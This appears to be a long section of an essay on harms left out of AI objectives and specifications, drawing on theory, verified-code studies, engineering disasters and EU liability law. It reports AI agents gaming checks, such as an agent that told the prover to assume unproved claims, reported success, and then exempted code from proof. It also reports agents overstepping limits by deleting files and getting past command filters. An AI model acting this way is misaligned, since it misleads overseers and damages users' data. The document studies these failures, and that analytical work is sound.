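Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes, and people want each one to be higher. People's utility U depends on all of them, but the AI's objective includes only J of them (J < L). A constraint C limits which states of the world are possible, and raising any attribute brings the world closer to that limit. At the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. The AI changes the world gradually until its objective is as high as possible.

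The first result is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the resources this frees to raise an attribute in its objective, so the process would not have converged.

Suppose software updates and hospitals share a network that can carry 100 units of traffic. Let x be the units that updates get and y the units that hospitals get, and suppose people value the result at √x + √y. The AI's objective includes only x.

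| Updates (x) | Hospitals (y) | AI's objective | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

At first the AI's work helps, because the updates were short of capacity. After the halfway point, each further gain for the updates is smaller than the resulting loss to the hospitals, and by the end people are worse off than at the start. The AI takes capacity from the hospitals only because no other capacity is left.

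The second result is that, for any level of utility, however low, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually brings utility down to that level or below if two conditions hold. One is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example it can't, because traffic can't fall below zero, so the value never drops below 10. The other is that, for every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

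Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the second condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the amount of attribute i. This is how much people gain for each unit of the shared limit spent on that attribute. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, the second condition holds, given some technical assumptions. In the network example, the sensitivity of updates is 1/(2√x), which is about 0.11 when x is 20 and 0.05 when x is 100.

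### When the theorem doesn't apply

The result depends on the attributes competing. If updates and hospitals used separate cables, the AI would have no reason to reduce the hospitals' traffic to speed up updates. Attributes can also improve together. A cleaning program that finishes sooner uses less of a laptop's battery, even if its specification never mentions batteries.

In the model, everything people value draws on one limited pool of resources. This assumption is reasonable for an AI powerful enough to compete with people for most of the available energy and land, but not for a program that sorts a list of names, because almost nothing people value would have to get worse for the program to get better.

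A floor also limits the damage. If the network reserves 40 units for everything other than updates, the AI stops at 60 units for updates and 40 for the rest, which is worth 14.1. The rule protects the hospitals even though they aren't listed in it, but somebody had to realise that networks can be overloaded.

A certificate doesn't require anything to be maximized, which is another reason for caution. The specification "updates get at least 40 units" is met when updates get 40 and the hospitals get 60, which is also worth 14.1. How much this helps depends on how demanding the specification is. "At least 95 units" leaves the hospitals no more than 5, so the best possible value is about 12, less than at the start. A very demanding specification can therefore have much the same effect as unlimited optimization.

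One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is to have the AI keep every unmentioned attribute fixed. Any improvement in a suitable objective is then a real improvement for people. They acknowledge that this is hard to do for "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes", and they cite the impact penalties of Armstrong and Levinstein and of Krakovna and colleagues as early attempts.

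The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an AI could destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before anyone intervened, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. If the AI never wastes resources in this way, people can guarantee an improvement, at least for a while, by telling it to increase the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the example they would start with updates and stop at 50 and 50, where the two sensitivities are equal. But they would need to know about the hospitals to compare them with the updates. Revising the objective therefore helps with attributes that people left out because they were hard to measure, but much less with harms nobody has thought of.

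The theorem is about an idealised world, and the paper includes no experiment with a real AI system. But it does show that where resources are shared, omissions cause harm systematically, because the optimizer diverts resources from whatever the objective leaves out.

### Weak specifications in AI-written verified code

Verified code offers the closest thing to an experiment, since researchers can compare what the checker accepted with what the user wanted. In the vericoding benchmark described earlier, Bursuc and colleagues found a striking example. One task was to sort a list and remove its duplicates, so that 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123 becomes 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. The specification required the result to be sorted and required, for every number x, that

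x is in the result ↔ (x is in the original list ∧ x occurs exactly once in the result)

A language model submitted a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, and the checker accepted the proof. The specification required the output to be sorted, and required that a number be in the output if and only if it occurs there exactly once. An empty list meets both requirements because it contains no numbers that could be out of order or repeated. Any sorted selection of different numbers from the original list would also pass.

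The author had put the condition about duplicates in the wrong place. The specification should have required that x is in the result if and only if it is in the original list, and separately that no number occurs twice in the result. In Lahiri's example of finding the elements two lists share, the specification accepted the empty list for a different reason. It required everything in the result to be in both lists, but didn't require every shared element to be in the result. In both cases the useless program is about the easiest one to write and prove correct, so a search for any program the checker will accept could easily end with it.

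Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful answers and judged that about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 percent had specifications mistranslated from another language. These figures cover only the tasks that a model solved, and weak specifications are probably easier to satisfy. For example, if 5 in every 100 specifications are too weak, and a model solves 80 percent of those tasks but 40 percent of the rest, it solves 4 tasks with weak specifications and 38 with good ones. Weak specifications then make up almost 10 percent of its successes. Keeping only certified artifacts therefore raises the share of weak specifications, even if no AI system tries to exploit them.

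### Defects that survived every proof

A larger project produced similar gaps. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes using AI coding agents to write security software in SPARK, a form of the programming language Ada designed for proof. Some of the code was still wrong after the prover had established all 49,280 required claims.

One fault was in the agent's code for an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. Another was in its code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The program combined several values to derive its secret keys, and the agent had put two of those values in the wrong order. The connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp's software exchanged it with a standard SSH program. The proofs for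 both pieces of code showed only that the program would run without errors such as using memory outside a list, and no specification covered the order of the values.

These look like ordinary slips that human programmers make too. A different episode in the project is better evidence about optimization. When an agent couldn't prove some claims, it inserted an instruction for the prover to assume them, then reported success. Philipp caught this and added a rule against it. The agent then began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof, which is very close to a nearest unblocked strategy. Philipp couldn't forbid all exemptions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs them. The project relied on written instructions and human review instead.

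Philipp's report covers one project and has no comparison group of human programmers doing the same work under the same rules. It therefore can't show whether AI systems exploit gaps more often than people do.

### How well AI systems write and check specifications

AI systems that wrote better specifications would leave fewer gaps to exploit. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write formal specifications for 581 programming problems described in ordinary language. The best model succeeded on 77.8 percent, the other leading models on 51 to 58 percent, and the freely available ones on 21 to 26 percent. Models often failed to specify problems they could solve with correct code.

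One example in the paper is finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that requires only a 20 at the chosen position also accepts position 3.

The most useful tests came from programming contests, where competitors look for inputs that break each other's programs. These inputs exposed faults in specifications that the contests' official tests had missed. This suggests that a gap can go unnoticed in normal use until someone has a reason to look for it. An optimizer can search for such gaps without anyone intending it to. A language model asked to judge the specifications also missed 26 percent of the failures that the tests caught.

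Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to improve that kind of judging in *claimcheck*. They point out that a model that has just read "sort a list" may interpret the specification as being about sorting even when it isn't. Their tool therefore has one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the user's request, and a second model compare the translation with the request. In one case, the request was to remove the first element of a list. The first model translated the specification as keeping everything except the last element, and the second flagged the mismatch.

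The tool flagged 94.5 percent of the faulty Dafny specifications and accepted 91.7 percent of the good ones. A single model that saw both texts averaged 84 percent accuracy across the two groups, or 89 percent when given a list of things to look for. All 182 faulty Dafny specifications had passed verification because the researchers included only those that did, so the test doesn't measure how often verification misses faults.

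Training can also reward completeness directly. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models to write specifications for existing programs. As training went on, a growing share of the models' specifications were stronger than the reference ones. Optimization worked against omissions here, and it could help reveal harms too. A full description of what the first disk cleaner does would include the deletion of personal folders, and an owner who read it would probably notice.

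### Missing wanted properties and missing harms

Almost all this evidence concerns specifications that failed to require a wanted property, as with the program that returns an empty list. The program that deletes the photographs has a different fault, because it does something extra. Optimization may affect the two faults differently. An AI system that searches for the artifacts easiest to prove correct will tend to find simple ones, and a simple program has few ways to damage anything. Selecting for ease of proof might even make unlisted harms rarer.

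The difference is sometimes less clear. If the sorting program overwrote the owner's address book with its output, the empty list would erase every contact. The same flaw in the specification would then cause a loss.

These studies show that specifications often have gaps and that a model sometimes produces an answer that meets the specification only because of a gap. They are only indirect evidence about harms. None of them had people and AI systems design artifacts to the same specification and then compared the harms that the specification left out, which would give better evidence.

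### Regrettable substitution

Chemical manufacturing provides evidence from real harms that didn't involve AI. When regulators restrict a substance, manufacturers look for a replacement that does the same job in the same machines, and the cheapest is often a close chemical relative. If the relative turns out to be harmful too, people call the change a regrettable substitution.

The standard example is bisphenol A, or BPA, which manufacturers used in hard plastic bottles, food can linings and till receipts. It weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. As restrictions spread, many makers of receipt paper switched to bisphenol S, or BPS. The two molecules differ only in the piece that joins their two rings. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies of BPA's substitutes. On average, BPS had about a third of BPA's oestrogen-like strength, and another substitute, BPF, was about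 as strong as BPA. Most of the studies used cells in a laboratory, so they don't show how much harm either substance does to people. In 2023 the European Union listed BPS as a substance of very high concern because it can damage reproduction and disrupt hormones.

The replacement of CFCs went better. Manufacturers eventually turned to hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do almost nothing to the ozone layer. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of the common refrigerant HFC-134a warms the climate roughly 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed to cut the use of HFCs. Still, HFC-134a causes far less warming than CFC-12, which it replaced in refrigerators and car air conditioning and which warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as carbon dioxide.

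These outcomes differ partly because the rules differed. Restrictions on BPA named a substance, so a molecule with nearly the same shape and effect was legal. The ozone treaty covered substances because they destroy ozone, which gave manufacturers a reason to leave chlorine out of the replacements. The treaty's original limits didn't address warming, even though the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown in 1975 that CFCs trap heat. The first generation of ozone-safe replacements still caused warming. An artifact's specification should therefore forbid the harmful effect where possible, because a ban on one cause leaves similar causes available.

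The two cases show that a search can repeatedly arrive at harmful options even when it isn't aimed at causing harm, because the features that make a substitute useful may be the same ones that made the original dangerous. They don't show how often substitutes are harmful, since harmless ones rarely become case studies.

### Quantilization

If optimization makes unlisted harms more likely, one response is to optimize less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces a method for this, quantilization, devised by the institute's Jessica Taylor. Her example of the danger is a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash.

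A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each design under some ordinary process, such as asking a randomly chosen engineer. It ranks the designs by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining designs at random, weighted by its original probability. With q = 0.001, it picks from the highest-scoring thousandth of ordinary designs.

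This limits harm without requiring anyone to list the harms. Every design in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other design becomes impossible. No harm can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

If one ordinary design in a million is disastrous and q is 0.001, the chance of disaster is at most 0.000001/0.001, or one in a thousand. It reaches one in a thousand only if every disastrous design scores in the top thousandth. If harm is unrelated to the score, the chance stays at one in a million. A system that always picks the highest-scoring design has no such limit, since that design might be one of the disastrous ones.

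The bound is useful only if harmful designs are rare in the base distribution. Engineers made leaded petrol and CFCs, and about a third of the new drugs in the study described above turned out to have a serious safety problem. If 2 percent of ordinary designs in some field do serious harm, then q = 0.001 gives a bound of 20, which is useless because no probability is above 1. Raising q to 0.1 lowers the bound to 20 percent, but then the quantilizer searches very little. For a new kind of artifact, there may be no ordinary designs to start from. A language model could imitate what engineers might produce, but the bound would then depend on how often its imitations are harmful, which could be far more often than one in a million.

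No one can measure the base rate of an unrecognised harm, though long experience with ordinary designs gives some assurance about harms that appear quickly.

A specification that few designs meet also weakens the bound on the chance of disaster. Suppose one ordinary design in a million is disastrous and only one in 100 meets the specification. The disastrous designs could all be among those that meet it, so the chance of disaster within that group could be as high as one in 10,000. Selecting the top thousandth of the group raises that limit to one in ten. The risk also grows with the number of artifacts. If each has an independent one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, a thousand artifacts have about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one.

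Quantilizing limits benefit as well as harm. If only one ordinary design in a billion is a breakthrough, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will find one at most once in a million attempts, on average. This makes it much less useful to people who want AI to produce designs no engineer would have thought of.

Quantilization is hard to verify when the designer is untrusted. The user receives one design and a proof about it, but the proof doesn't show that the AI picked the design at random. A malicious AI could falsely claim that it had.

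A user can limit this risk if they have a source of ordinary designs that doesn't depend on the untrusted AI. Suppose the source produces 1,000 designs, and the AI may only choose one and write the proof for it. If each design has a one in a million chance of being disastrous, the chance that any of the 1,000 is disastrous is at most one in a thousand. This limit holds even if the AI always picks the worst design, but the AI can no longer contribute a design of its own.

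## Can harm be judged from the design, or only from its use?

Choosing a design more cautiously helps only if the danger comes from the design. Often the danger also depends on who uses the design, where, and alongside what. As the example of lead in toys and X-ray shielding showed, a specification that describes only the artifact can't permit a safe use while forbidding a harmful one. People disagree about how much harm depends on context in this way, and about whether adding context to the specification solves the problem.

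A well-made design can do harm in four ways. People may use it in conditions its designers didn't assume. It may interact badly with other systems or with the people who operate it. Many copies together may cause harm that a single copy can't. And someone may use it to hurt people on purpose.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on the previous model, Ariane 4.

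The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. One function aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in the last few seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the function to keep running, but the project kept the feature, apparently because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

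The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, the number stayed below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and after 37 seconds the number became too large. The software treated this as a fault and shut down its computer, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

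The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and because they believed these were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem.

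The same program was therefore safe in one rocket and destroyed another. But this is weaker evidence than it seems that harm can be judged only from use. Engineers had predicted the flight path, and anyone who compared it with the program could have found the failure before the launch, though not from the program alone.

A proof that the conversion never fails would probably have helped. It would have had to show that the number stays between −32,768 and 32,767 for as long as the function runs. Nothing in the program's text guarantees this, so the proof would have needed an explicit assumption about the rocket's speed. Someone on the new project could then have compared that assumption with the new flight path. The Board similarly wanted a mandatory statement of the limits on the use of every mission-critical device.

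### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It acted when a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wings and the oncoming air. False readings from this sensor triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

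Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the rating determined which safety requirements the design had to meet. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the rating rested on the assumption that pilots would easily recognise the problem, act immediately to counter it, and follow the procedure they had learned for a runaway stabilizer. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to assume this. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the guidance gave pilots three seconds to respond.

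Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail directly. In a real sensor failure, the false reading also sets off other alarms. The pilot's control column shakes to warn of a stall, and the display shows messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The simulator test included none of these alarms. On the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes while the crew dealt with several alarms. They countered it each time until the last few.

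On the flight before, a different crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault, so the two flights come unusually close to an experiment that changes the people but not the artifact. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators, recounts that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned the crew that the aircraft was diving. The captain eventually switched off the electric control of the tail, and the crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight.

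The captain's written report mentioned only some of the symptoms. A message that the two angle sensors disagreed would probably have led mechanics to the fault, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air hadn't chosen. KNKT points out that neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this software mistake before the aircraft entered service.

This hazard was already on the list. The mistake was in rating its severity, which depended on what pilots would do, so a longer list wouldn't have fixed the rating. Still, part of the danger was visible in the design, because MCAS relied on a single sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists that reliance among the investigators' nine contributing factors, and a reviewer could have objected to it without knowing anything about pilots. The NTSB also thought manufacturers could test assumptions about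 people in advance, and recommended that they consider every alarm that might accompany a failure.

### Scale and misuse

Neither of these failures required many aircraft or rockets. When harm comes from scale, each copy may be fine on its own, as with the corrected disk cleaner that overloads the hospitals' network. All the copies have the same text, so nobody can tell how many there are by inspecting one.

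Copies also tend to fail together. If 1,000 different programs each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, about 10 fail on an average day and almost never more than 30. If all 1,000 are copies of one program that fails on 1 percent of days, the average is still 10, but on one day in a hundred they all fail at once.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, applies this to AI agents. Many agents run on the same model, so one fault can affect all of them at once. They could also cause harm while working normally, for example by flooding emergency phone lines meant for people or by withdrawing money from banks simultaneously. Stein describes such harms as mostly theoretical so far.

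Deliberate misuse is the hardest case for a certificate. A program that finds the weak points in a network works the same way for the network's owner and a thief, and the proof that it works is valid for both. The design still matters, because a designer can leave out a dangerous function or make it work only with the owner's key. But when a tool has both good and bad uses, harm also depends on the user's intention, which can't be judged from the design.

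Stein argues that an agent's tools largely determine how much damage it can do. A misbehaving agent that can only analyse data may deceive its user, but it can't delete a database. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change things rose from 27 to 65 percent of the use of public agent tools. (This is an estimate from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever used the tool.)

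### What AI agents do to people's files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub pages where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as harm that had happened, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

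They measured the impact of the 207 incidents and attacks, leaving out unknown values. Overwriting made up 44 percent, deletion 39 percent, and leaks of secrets such as passwords 17 percent. In 42 percent of the reports, the harm reached outside the agent's project to system files, personal files or stored secrets. Among cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the data, 40 percent involved permanent harm.

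These figures are shares of complaints, not of tasks, so the study doesn't show how often agents damage files. People rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong, and someone whose password leaked may never find out.

It is more informative about why protection failed. Many programs that run agents check the text of each command against a list of patterns. If the list forbids "rm", the usual command for deleting a file, an agent can delete the file with a line of Python instead. An ordinary command can also have unexpected effects. For example, building a program may run a script that came with one of its components, and that script may read the user's security keys. Zhong and colleagues found such filters failing in 52 reports. In 77 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the commands the agent could run.

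A permission on a folder works differently because it applies to every program that tries to open the folder, whatever the program's text. YoloFS, a file system built around this idea, requires the user's approval before an agent opens a sensitive location and holds back all changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

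Judging a program from its text may still be possible. A filter only matches strings, but a verifier works out what a program does, so with the complete code it could detect that the build script reads the keys. But agents often download code while they work, so the complete text may not exist when the user has to decide. A permission still works in that case, because the system enforces it at the moment of use. Permissions still require judgement, because someone has to decide which folders are sensitive, and a permission to edit a file allows bad edits as well as good ones.

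### Certificates with conditions

Engineers can include the context of use in a certificate through an assume-guarantee contract. The contract has an assumption A about how the surroundings behave and a guarantee G about the result. A component M meets the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

where each letter stands for a set of possible behaviours. In words: whenever the surroundings behave as assumed, the guarantee holds. If the assumption fails, the contract requires nothing. Hoare's preconditions and postconditions have the same structure.

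One component's guarantee can serve as another's assumption. Rueß and Burton use the example of an automatic emergency brake, in which a neural network detects obstacles and a controller operates the brakes. Let S be the set of safe states, in which the car has enough distance from everything around it. The engineers work out wp(controller)(S), the weakest precondition, which is the set of all inputs from which the controller keeps the car in S. The network then has to satisfy

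perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S) for every x in S

If it does, the car stays safe, and two teams can work on the components separately. They can also replace the controller without checking the network again, as long as the new controller is safe with every input that was safe for the old one. (Rueß and Burton print this condition the wrong way round, which would allow a controller that is safe with fewer inputs.) The Ariane project similarly needed to check that the new rocket's flight path lay within the conditions the old software assumed, but nobody had written those conditions down.

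In automated driving, the assumed conditions are called the operational design domain. A domain might be motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 60 km/h. The certificate then means "safe if these conditions hold".

A domain is better than a list of forbidden conditions in one respect, because it lists what is permitted and so excludes any kind of road that nobody thought of. The person who deploys an artifact also usually knows the place better than its designer does. But a short description leaves out nearly everything about the conditions it permits. "A motorway in daylight" includes lorries of every colour, and Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash that resulted from a rare combination of a white lorry, a bright sky, the lorry's height and its angle to the car. The specification's author therefore has to list every condition that matters instead of every harm, and can overlook a condition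 for the same reasons as a harm.

Who writes the assumptions also matters. If an assumption is never true, M ∩ A is empty and every program meets the contract. The original disk cleaner provably deletes no photographs if the proof may assume that the disk contains none. An untrusted AI that chooses its own assumptions could certify almost anything, much as Philipp's coding agent instructed the prover to assume what it couldn't prove. People should therefore approve each assumption and prefer designs that need few of them. The Ariane Inquiry Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function at lift-off, which removes the need for an assumption about the speed of the flight.

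### Stopping when a condition fails

Writing a condition down doesn't ensure that anyone obeys it. The crash with the white lorry happened in Florida in 2016. The car's manual said that its steering system was for motorways and similar roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, and this road had crossing traffic. Investigators recommended that manufacturers build in limits on where people can use such systems.

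An artifact could go further by monitoring its own conditions and stopping when one of them fails. This works well for conditions that are easy to measure, such as speed or location, and can also deal with some effects of scale. For example, the publisher of the disk cleaner could release it to 1,000 computers, then 10,000, then 100,000, and stop if the network slowed down.

But Ariane 5 had a monitor of this kind. The software detected that a number was out of range and stopped, exactly as specified. This was disastrous because the rocket couldn't fly without the unit, and the unit couldn't restart in flight. The Inquiry Board thought the unit should have kept sending its best estimate. The NTSB found that the crew of the Ethiopian flight apparently did switch off the electric control of the tail. But MCAS had already left the aircraft so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling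 back on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, the electric control was evidently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

Stopping an artifact works only if there is a safe state and enough time to reach it. Handing control to a person isn't always possible either. Rueß and Burton point out that an emergency brake has to act faster than people can. Some artifacts can't be stopped at all. Nobody could have recalled CFCs from the stratosphere, for instance.

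Some conditions are also hard to monitor. A sensor can measure airspeed much more easily than whether a pilot understands what is happening, and someone who intends harm will try to remove the monitor. People may also remove a monitor that interferes too often. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, automatic approval of the agent's actions contributed to the problem. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

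Like a monitor for a world model, a monitor for conditions of use gives little protection against a condition that nobody recognised as relevant.

### Liability for harms nobody listed

Courts have to decide who pays for a harm even if nobody listed it in advance, and they usually do this by applying a general standard afterwards. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is an important example because it covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for countries to write it into national law.

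The directive also counts "digital manufacturing files" as products. These are templates that machines use to make physical objects, so the law can cover an AI-designed part before anyone makes it. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has someone design it, or sells it under their own name. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers too. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

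Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use and how other products used with it could foreseeably affect it. The preamble extends foreseeable use to misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The EU's AI Act similarly defines reasonably foreseeable misuse to include what may result from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on stating "safe if these conditions hold" when it should expect people to ignore the conditions. The directive also doesn't list a valid certificate as a ground for exemption from liability, though a certificate could serve as evidence.

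The owner of the disk in the earlier example could claim for the lost photographs, because the directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. Patients injured when the hospital's network failed could also claim, although they never bought the program. They would normally have to prove the defect and the causal link. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume what they can't prove, provided they show it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

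The development-risk defence matters most for harms that nobody had conceived of. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect; proving that the company itself didn't know is not enough. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the same phrase in the previous directive refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not to an industry's usual practice. Under the new directive, if the manufacturer keeps control of a product, for example through software updates, knowledge from that later period also counts.

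This distinction resembles the one between inconceivable and conceivable harms. Under such a rule, the makers of leaded petrol would have had a weak defence in the 1920s, because people already knew that lead was poisonous. A maker of CFCs would have had a strong defence until 1974. Thalidomide would have been harder to decide, because nobody had shown that it injured a foetus, but a test on the right animals could have. Cheap AI searches for hazards may narrow the defence further, because makers will find it harder to argue that nobody could have discovered a defect if a widely available system would have found it.

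Countries can differ on who pays for a harm that nobody could have discovered. The development-risk defence leaves the cost with the injured person, and without it the manufacturer pays. The previous directive let countries abolish the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, and Spain did so for food and medicines. The new directive lets countries keep such rules and introduce new ones for particular kinds of product, provided the new rules serve the public interest and are proportionate.

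Liability gives companies a reason to look for harms before they release a product, even if no regulator has listed them. But it can't make them find a harm that no one could know about, and it compensates people only after they have been harmed. The right to compensation generally expires after ten years, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear. A company can also go bankrupt if the damage is large enough. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for cases where the manufacturer can't pay, but doesn't require them to.
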